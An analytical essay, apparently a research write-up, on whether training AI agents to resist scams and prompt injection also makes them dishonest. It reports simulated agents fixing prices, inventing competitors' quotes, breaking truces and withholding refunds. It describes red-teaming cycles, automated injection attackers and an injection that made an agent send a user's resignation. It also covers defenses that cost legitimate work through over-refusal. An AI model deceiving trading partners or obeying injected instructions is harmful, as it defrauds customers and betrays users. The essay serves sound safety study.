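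Opus 4.6 was already forming cartels and deceiving other parties before Opus 4.7 existed, which raises another doubt. Anthropic may have given Opus 4.6 similar training, since the system card mentions Opus 4.7 only as an example. If it didn't, something else in the training of these models also produces the behavior.

Anthropic's explanation is still credible, because the company has access to the training details and gains little by announcing that it made one model dishonest and its successor gullible. But an outsider with only the two models' results could not have identified the removed training as the cause.

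### Hidden instructions

Anthropic also tested how well the models resist prompt injection. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting, without the detectors that Anthropic adds to its products. The figures for Opus 5, which came out in July, are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
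| Tool use, within 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% | not tested |
| Coding, per attempt | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Using a computer's screen, per attempt | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Web browser, per attempt | 40.0% | 31.5% | 3.70% |

Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 everywhere except in the browser. The browser result is weak evidence in favor of Opus 4.8, because professional testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the other models.

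In coding, Opus 4.7's advantage on single attempts disappeared when the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The attacker succeeded at least once in 60.0% of scenarios against Opus 4.7 and in 57.5% against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 did resist attacks better in the computer test, where the attacker succeeded in 1 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.7 and 7 against Opus 4.8.

These results fit the idea that practice against adversarial agents had also helped Opus 4.7 resist hidden instructions. But Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 less often mistakes harmless content for an attack, and it considers the new balance between robustness and false alarms an improvement in coding. Part of the drop in resistance may therefore come from making the model less suspicious. The earlier tests of false web pages and tools also suggested that resistance to hidden instructions is a poor guide to how well an agent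 spots a swindler.

Opus 5 was roughly ten times as resistant to hidden instructions as Opus 4.8. It was also at least as honest with users as other recent Claude models on nearly all of Anthropic's measures, although it more often stated guesses with too much confidence. So Anthropic could make a model much harder to hijack without making it mislead users more. These results don't show how such a model treats suppliers and rivals.

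### Cheating returns in later models

The misconduct returned in June with Claude Fable 5, but profits did not recover. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. Yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. In Arena it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 had given up most of these tactics.

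Some of Fable 5's collusion may be due to how often it emailed other agents, which was about six times as often as Opus 4.8 did. But its emails were also more than twice as likely to try to coordinate with rivals. Fable 5 shows that a model can be dishonest without being good at business.

In July, Opus 5 was both dishonest and successful. Its average balance on Andon Labs' leaderboard is $11,182, a record at the time that GPT-6 Astra has since broken. Opus 5 led Opus 4.7 by only $245, and the margins of error were $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7, so the two were effectively tied. Opus 5 earned its balance running a business alone, with no rival agents to make agreements with.

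TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its Arena games, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed that rivals divide up the products or agree on minimum prices.

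Opus 5 also kept money it owed customers. Over six games it paid $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

Paying refunds honestly would not have cost Opus 5 much. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds come to about $109 per game, or 1.5% of its final balance, which TechFeed puts at roughly $7,400. Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, so withholding refunds didn't win it the round. GPT-5.6 Sol was also dishonest, since it broke the price agreement it had arranged.

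In the July system card, Anthropic calls Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date", based on an automated audit of the model's behavior. This is compatible with the Arena results because the audit covers little of what happens between agents. Another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, flagged this gap when asked to review a draft of the assessment, and Anthropic plans to include interactions between agents in future. Unlike the Opus 4.8 card, the Opus 5 card has no section on Vending-Bench. It describes the training only in terms of data sources and general aims, so it's unclear from the card whether Anthropic had brought back the business training or found a safer replacement.

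Opus 5.5 refused to join cartels but still lied to suppliers, so a model can stop cheating in one way and continue in another. "Dishonesty" may be too broad a term for what the training changes.

### GPT-5.5 as a counterexample

In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) traces the claim that it won with clean tactics to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has an obvious interest in the result. The claim is mostly right. GPT-5.5 quoted suppliers real prices and refunded every customer who asked, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested. But GPT-5.5 also joined price cartels in those games. In the June games against Fable 5, it turned down every invitation to collude.

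The simulation told both models to do whatever it takes to maximize their balances, but GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 while deceiving suppliers and customers far less. This also weakens the excuse that Opus 4.7 was only following instructions.

GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence that an agent can be honest and also hard to cheat, because we can't tell from its balance how much it lost to fraudulent suppliers. When the models ran businesses alone, GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7, which still held the record in June.

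GPT-5.5 was also fairly easy to hijack. When Anthropic compared models from several developers on a prompt-injection test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and the test doesn't cover dishonest suppliers. Still, GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence that an agent can make money honestly than that an honest agent can resist exploitation.

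### Why profit would reward both

If training scores an agent only on profit, it will reinforce any behavior that raises profit. Suppose an agent practices buying stock, with GRPO comparing 16 attempts at the task. Checking the supplier avoids a scam and adds 0.5 to the reward. Inventing a rival's quote gets a lower price and adds 0.2. Four attempts do both, four only check, four only lie and four do neither:

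| Behavior | Reward | Advantage | Reward if each lie costs 0.4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and lies | 0.7 | +1.30 | 0.3 | +0.56 |
| Only checks | 0.5 | +0.56 | 0.5 | +1.30 |
| Only lies | 0.2 | −0.56 | −0.2 | −1.30 |
| Does neither | 0 | −1.30 | 0 | −0.56 |

With profit as the only reward, the advantages add up to about +7.4 across attempts that include a check and about +3.0 across attempts that include a lie, so the update makes both habits more common. If the grader subtracts 0.4 for each lie, the total for lying becomes −3.0, while the total for checking stays at +7.4. The agent then learns to check suppliers and to stop inventing quotes. In this example, the only thing lying and checking have in common is that both increase profit.

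The misconduct in Vending-Bench fits this explanation well, because withholding refunds and fixing prices increase an agent's balance, just as avoiding scams does. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 withheld refunds from customers who had received faulty goods, but if cheating were a by-product of learning self-defense, agents should mostly cheat the parties who threaten them. Price-fixing is even harder to explain as defense, because an agent that joins a cartel cooperates with its rivals at its customers' expense.

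The instruction to maximize the balance could also produce this pattern on its own, but it can't explain why Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 behaved so differently, since both received it. Andon Labs likewise thinks that models misbehave if their training environment rewards them for it, and that they then look for excuses.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) found that competition increased deceit, but that result doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Competition makes a successful lie more valuable, so an agent that learns from its profits should lie more, whether or not it is also learning to protect itself.

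### Could the link go deeper?

Resistance and dishonesty may still be more closely connected than the calculation implies, because an agent that learns how swindlers invent quotes also learns how to invent one itself. But an agent can know how a trick works without using it, just as auditors can study fraud without committing it.

More seriously, practice against cheats might change how an agent sees everyone it deals with. After thousands of episodes among liars, it might come to treat all trade as a contest in which cheating is acceptable. Penalizing invented quotes would then stop only that behavior, and the agent would find other ways to take advantage of people. Opus 4.8's broader honesty gives this idea some support, since a harsh view of other people could also have affected Opus 4.7's other work. But this evidence is weak because the two models also differ in many other ways.

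Opus 5 is evidence that dishonesty toward trading partners doesn't always spread to users. It lied to simulated suppliers and ignored simulated customers, but on most measures it misled users no more than other recent Claude models did. It seems to have treated the people it worked for differently from the people it traded with, which is reassuring for a company that employs such an agent but not for its suppliers.

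The evidence therefore favors the view that resistance and dishonesty appear together because agents are rewarded for profit. Fable 5 was dishonest but not successful, GPT-5.5 was successful and mostly honest, and the worst misconduct harmed people whom no agent needed to resist. The evidence does not yet include a model that clearly loses little to swindlers and also deals honestly with everyone else. Until someone measures both in the same model, a deeper link between resistance and dishonesty remains possible.

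Changing the reward is also harder in practice than in the calculation. A simulation keeps every email, so a grader can compare a quote the agent claims to have with the quotes it received. Misleading hints and promises the agent never meant to keep are much harder to grade. A grader that catches only plain lies may teach the agent to prefer subtle ones. Andon Labs' suspicion that Fable 5 avoids only the more detectable offenses would fit this.

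When the aim is only to teach resistance, a designer could avoid part of this problem by rewarding the agent for refusing fraudulent offers and accepting honest ones at a fair price, rather than for total profit. Inventing a quote would then earn nothing, even if the grader never noticed it. The agent would learn less about negotiating better prices, so the designer would have to teach that separately, with a grader that checks what the agent says as well as what it pays.

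## Can later training or fixed procedures close the gap?

Later training can make an agent much harder to hijack with attacks like those it has practiced against, and fixed procedures can stop some frauds that the agent doesn't recognize. Neither has yet given an agent general skepticism about false information or a habit of following rules that nobody enforces. Both also have drawbacks, mainly that the agent delays or abandons some legitimate work.

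### More attacks, but not more kinds of attack

Developers often harden a finished agent by running an automated attacker against it, saving every attack that works, and training the agent on the collection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a bigger collection doesn't always give better protection.

He and colleagues used two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which are language models trained by RL to write prompt injections. Each attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each attacker's working attacks and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attack methods. They repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method in which the model imitates recorded examples of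 correct behavior.

The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three methods hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 8 | 6 |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave worse protection in three of the four comparisons. But the two Llama collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of size. In the two Qwen comparisons, PISmith's collection did better in one and worse, by a much wider margin, in the other. The test was also unusually hard. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 tasks against an unprotected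 Qwen3-4B. The results show that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee better protection, but they don't show that bigger collections usually make protection worse.

He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a lack of variety in training attacks. Suppose an attacker discovers that an agent obeys messages saying its purchase is complete and giving it a new task. The attacker can produce thousands of versions of this trick by changing the wording, the product and the email address. An agent that trains on all of them may still obey an instruction disguised as an item on its own to-do list. How exploitable the agent is therefore depends on which tricks still work on it rather than how many examples it has seen.

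RL tends to narrow an attacker's repertoire because it reinforces whatever already succeeds. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracked this narrowing in an automated attacker. Midway through training, attacks with the most common four-word opening had average advantages of +0.07 to +0.28, while other attacks averaged −0.01 to −0.07. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the average difference between attacks written for the same purpose fell by 35 to 40% in each of three runs, even though the attacks kept succeeding.

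PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures to encourage variety, but these compare wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues instead had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and built a list of the basic tricks from these descriptions. Their own attacker earns a bonus for using something new:

bonus = S × (1 − E)

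S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and E measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the known tricks explain the attack. A working attack that mostly repeats a known trick might have an E of 0.9 and earn 0.1, while one with an E of 0.2 would earn 0.8. The list keeps old tricks, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by reusing them.

This attacker's collection gave the best protection in all four settings. With RL, the number of hijacked tasks fell to 8 for Qwen and 4 for Llama. The attacker's list of tricks also explained unfamiliar attacks better, with an average E of about 0.60 for Qwen, compared with 0.20 for RL-Hammer's. But the attacker also found the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen, so variety and volume increased together. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that low variety is the only cause, and they didn't check the E scores against human judgments. A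 cleaner experiment would train agents on equally large collections that differ only in variety.

The full method also trains the agent, before it acts, to look for instructions in the material it has just read and to confirm that each planned action serves a goal the user set. After this training, attackers that could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the test tasks. The most vulnerable model, GPT-OSS-20B, had been hijacked on 92.5% of the tasks before the training.

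These checks help an agent refuse orders from strangers, which is one part of dealing with people who want to exploit it. They don't help the agent spot a false stock figure, because it learns that outside material may supply facts but not new goals. They probably wouldn't make it keep an unenforced rule either, because an agent that raises its own spending cap to pay the user's invoices is still serving a goal the user set.

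### Attack, retrain and attack again

A collection of attacks also becomes outdated, because attackers can adapt to the agent that trained on it. Google DeepMind saw this when it trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of automatically generated injections. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. These attacks used tools that were not in the training, so some protection transferred.

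The developers then let the attackers adapt to the new model. The strongest method, in which a language model keeps revising its most promising attacks, extracted a passport number through the email tool 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0. Through the calendar tool, which the training had left out, it succeeded 94.6% of the time, down from 100%. A method based on strings of random words never succeeded through the calendar tool, where it had previously worked 98.6% of the time. So the training made some attacks much harder, but the protection was much weaker than the test with old attacks had suggested.

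A developer can respond by repeating the cycle, as OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes for the company's browser agent. An attacker trained by RL drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the copy's reasoning and revises the draft. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that still work and runs the attacker again. In one attack found this way, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

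Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, and the company says the attacker has found tricks that its human testers missed. That is a good reason to expect the cycle to help. But OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the retraining, so its account doesn't show how much the cycle helps.

The cycle can also stall as the agent improves, because an attacker trained by RL has almost nothing to learn from when nearly every attack fails. This is a problem that He and colleagues expect in a second round of their own method. Anthropic had a similar problem while testing Claude Opus 4.8. An automated attacker from Gray Swan couldn't break Anthropic's latest models at first, so Gray Swan had to train a stronger attacker against older models.

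People can supply new ideas when automated attackers run out of them. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week live bug bounty, in which expert testers competed for prizes by hijacking models whose identities they didn't know. The bounty had 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and web browsing. A tester could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, so there was no reward for repeating a trick on the same target, though testers could still use one trick in several scenarios.

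Opus 4.8 was more resistant than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and comparable models from other developers, but less resistant than Opus 4.7. If anything, the comparison with other developers' models understates Claude's resistance, because Claude ran without the extra detectors in Anthropic's products, while rival models kept any protection they normally have. The testers could respond to each model's answers, so this is better evidence than results from a fixed list of attacks. But it measures resistance to hidden instructions, not to the fraudulent wholesalers who took so much of Opus 4.8's money. Anthropic presents the bounty as a test and was preparing another for Opus 5 in July.

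Developers may have to repeat the work for every new model, because resistance to attacks doesn't always carry over. In tests of web browsing, attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against Claude Mythos Preview but 29.7% against the later Mythos 5. Anthropic then updated the safeguards outside the model, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Because the update came after Anthropic had seen the earlier results, the perfect score is weak evidence about untried attacks.

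In principle, the same cycle could teach an agent to spot deception. The developer would reward the attacker when the agent believes a false price or a forged reference, rather than when it follows the attacker's instructions. The grader would need the correct answer in each case, which is easy to provide in a simulation. None of these laboratory accounts describes this kind of training.

### Learning from real transactions

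Records of a deployed agent's work are a poor source of training data, even though the agent encounters real scams that developers would otherwise have to invent.

The main problem is that an undetected fraud looks like a success. In the earlier invoice example, checking is worthwhile when more than 2.5% of invoices are fraudulent. Suppose the true figure is 5%, but the company discovers only 30% of the frauds it pays. Its records will then show fraud in just 1.5% of unchecked invoices. An agent trained on these records would learn to stop checking, and its average loss would rise from 0.03 to 0.05 per invoice. If a share p of invoices is fraudulent and the company discovers a share d of the frauds it pays, the records favor checking only when:

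p × d > 0.025

At a fraud rate of 5%, the company would have to discover more than half of the frauds before an agent could learn the right lesson from its records.

Companies also discover losses late. An audit in September may reveal that an invoice paid in March was false, and the company may have replaced the model that paid it by then. The agent will have taken thousands of other actions since, so a drop in annual profit doesn't show which one was the mistake.

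Even a fraud that is discovered quickly is hard to train on directly, because it happened only once. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task, for example 16, but the company has only one attempt involving the real fraudster.

Investigation can solve part of this problem. Once a company has worked out what happened, a designer can rebuild the case as an environment, with the swindler's messages, the records the agent could have consulted and a grader set up to treat the invoice as false. The agent can then attempt the case as often as necessary, which is a much stronger lesson than the training pages in the hospital phishing trial. The designer would need to vary the case, or the agent might learn to recognize only that one swindler. OpenAI already does something like this for prompt injection by imitating attacks it sees outsiders use and adding them to its training cycle.

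Investigated cases are a biased sample, though, because they include only frauds that somebody noticed and so miss the cleverest ones. A company could reduce this bias by investigating some paid invoices at random. If 5% are fraudulent, a thorough audit of 100 would find about five, including some that nobody had suspected. Random audits could also uncover broken rules, such as an order split in two to avoid the approval threshold. Ordinary feedback would rarely reveal this, since nobody has a reason to complain when the vendor is paid and the chairs arrive.

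Memory can help without retraining. An agent that keeps a note saying a supplier took its money and sent nothing can avoid that supplier the next day. This protection is narrow, because the swindler can come back under another name or plant false notes. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack on agents that research teams published in July. A swindler could, for example, get an agent to record that it has already verified a certain bank account. The notes would be safer if software wrote them from events the swindler can't fake, such as a delivery the warehouse has confirmed.

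Of the remedies that change the agent itself, learning from investigated cases is the most promising way to teach it to spot deception, because the cases contain real lies. But this conclusion is based only on how the training works, and an experiment is needed to measure how much an agent gains.

### Procedures that need no judgment

If an agent hasn't learned to spot deception, a company can also protect it by making it follow a procedure, such as calling the number already on file to confirm any change of bank details.

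Project Vend offers some evidence for this approach. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, Anthropic instructed it to check both with its research tools before replying. The prices and delivery times it quoted rose but became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and compares such procedures to an "institutional memory" that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. Claudius's newer model and better tools may also have contributed.

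The manager agent, Seymour Cash, was much less successful. Anthropic had added it partly to stop Claudius from giving away too much, and required Claudius to get Seymour's approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the amount of store credit, both of which gave up an item's whole price instead of part of it. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

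Some of those approvals may have been right, since a customer with a faulty product deserves a refund. But Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour, and says Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Suppose Claudius lets through 30% of bad requests. Adding a second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce this to 9% if the two made unrelated mistakes, but would leave it at 30% if they made exactly the same ones.

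The shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom is the clearest example of the difference between a check that needs judgment and one that doesn't. Seymour asked for confirmation of the forged board minutes but gave in without it. Software that blocked all free orders until a named colleague confirmed the meeting would have protected the shop, however persuasive the journalist was. The price checks also depended on judgment, because Anthropic imposed them through Claudius's instructions and Claudius could have skipped them.

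A good procedure works even if the swindler knows about it. A swindler who knows that the agent will call the number on file still can't answer that phone. An approval threshold is weaker, because someone who knows the threshold can split a payment into amounts below it. As the wallet experiment showed, an approval rule also does little good if the agent can approve its own request.

Procedures can also protect against hidden instructions. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the outside material. A web page can therefore supply a price but can't add a payment to the plan. In He and colleagues' tests, CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 1.7%. It doesn't protect the agent from false information, such as a wrong price on the page.

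Procedures can make up for all three missing skills, but only in situations that someone has foreseen. They make an agent keep a rule by enforcing it, so the agent gets no better at keeping rules that remain unenforced. For example, even with the price checks, Claudius accepted the unsupported votes for the manager's name because it had no procedure for counting votes.

### What caution costs

An agent that refuses everyone can't be cheated, so a low rate of successful attacks means little unless we also know how much work the agent still does. When He and colleagues, who measured both, trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate correct behavior using the PISmith and RL-Hammer collections, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to about 16%. They suggest that such training can lead an agent to give up whenever harmless text is worded like a command. A lower hijacking rate could therefore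 be partly due to the agent doing less.

Rewarding the agent only for resisting the attack and also finishing the task should discourage this, but it didn't fully solve the problem. Quitting early and obeying the attacker both earn 0, so the agent can't tell from its reward which mistake it made. He and colleagues therefore also scored each word the agent wrote, by comparing how likely the model was to write it under two different instructions:

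word score = log(P₁ / P₂)

P₁ is the word's probability when the model is told to ignore the injected text, and P₂ is its probability when the model is told to obey it. A positive score reinforces the word. With this addition, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks instead of 60.8%, a difference of only four tasks out of 97.

The table compares this method with defenses that leave Qwen3-4B unchanged. The time is for ordinary office tasks.

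| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% | 4.4 |
| PromptGuard (discards suspicious material) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% | 5.1 |
| DataSentinel (tests material for injections) | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% | 43.8 |
| MELON (runs the agent a second time) | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% | 8.9 |
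| CaMeL (fixes the plan in advance) | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% | not measured |
| PIPETTE (further training) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% | 4.6 |

PromptGuard has no visible downside until an attack arrives. It then discards the entire suspicious page or email, including the facts the agent needs, so the agent completes fewer tasks than it would with no defense. A dishonest vendor could exploit this by posting an obvious injection in the reviews on a competitor's page. PromptGuard would discard the page, and the competitor would lose the sale.

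DataSentinel makes each office task take about ten times as long. In Project Vend, by contrast, some of the extra waiting was only apparent, because Claudius's earlier delivery dates had been too optimistic.

Needless suspicion is harder to measure, and an agent can be hesitant without being careful. Pre-release testers complained that Opus 4.8 often paused to ask unnecessary questions, yet in Vending-Bench the same model paid thousands of dollars for a worthless membership. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 occasionally speculated during training that its task "might be a trap". An agent that learns to look for traps set by its trainers won't necessarily look for dishonest suppliers.

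Unlike the email assistant Fiu, an agent that buys supplies can't treat every message as an attack, because it needs to deal with honest vendors. General suspicion is most likely to hurt new vendors, since they have no track record, and they may also offer the best prices.

A procedure costs much less if it applies only where fraud would do serious damage. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which 30 ask for payment to a new bank account. If a confirmation call takes ten minutes, calling about every invoice would take 167 hours a month, while calling about the 30 changes would take five hours and cost $200 at $40 an hour. If a diverted payment would lose $20,000, preventing one every eight years would cover the cost of the calls. The calls would not catch a vendor who keeps the same bank account but sends defective goods.
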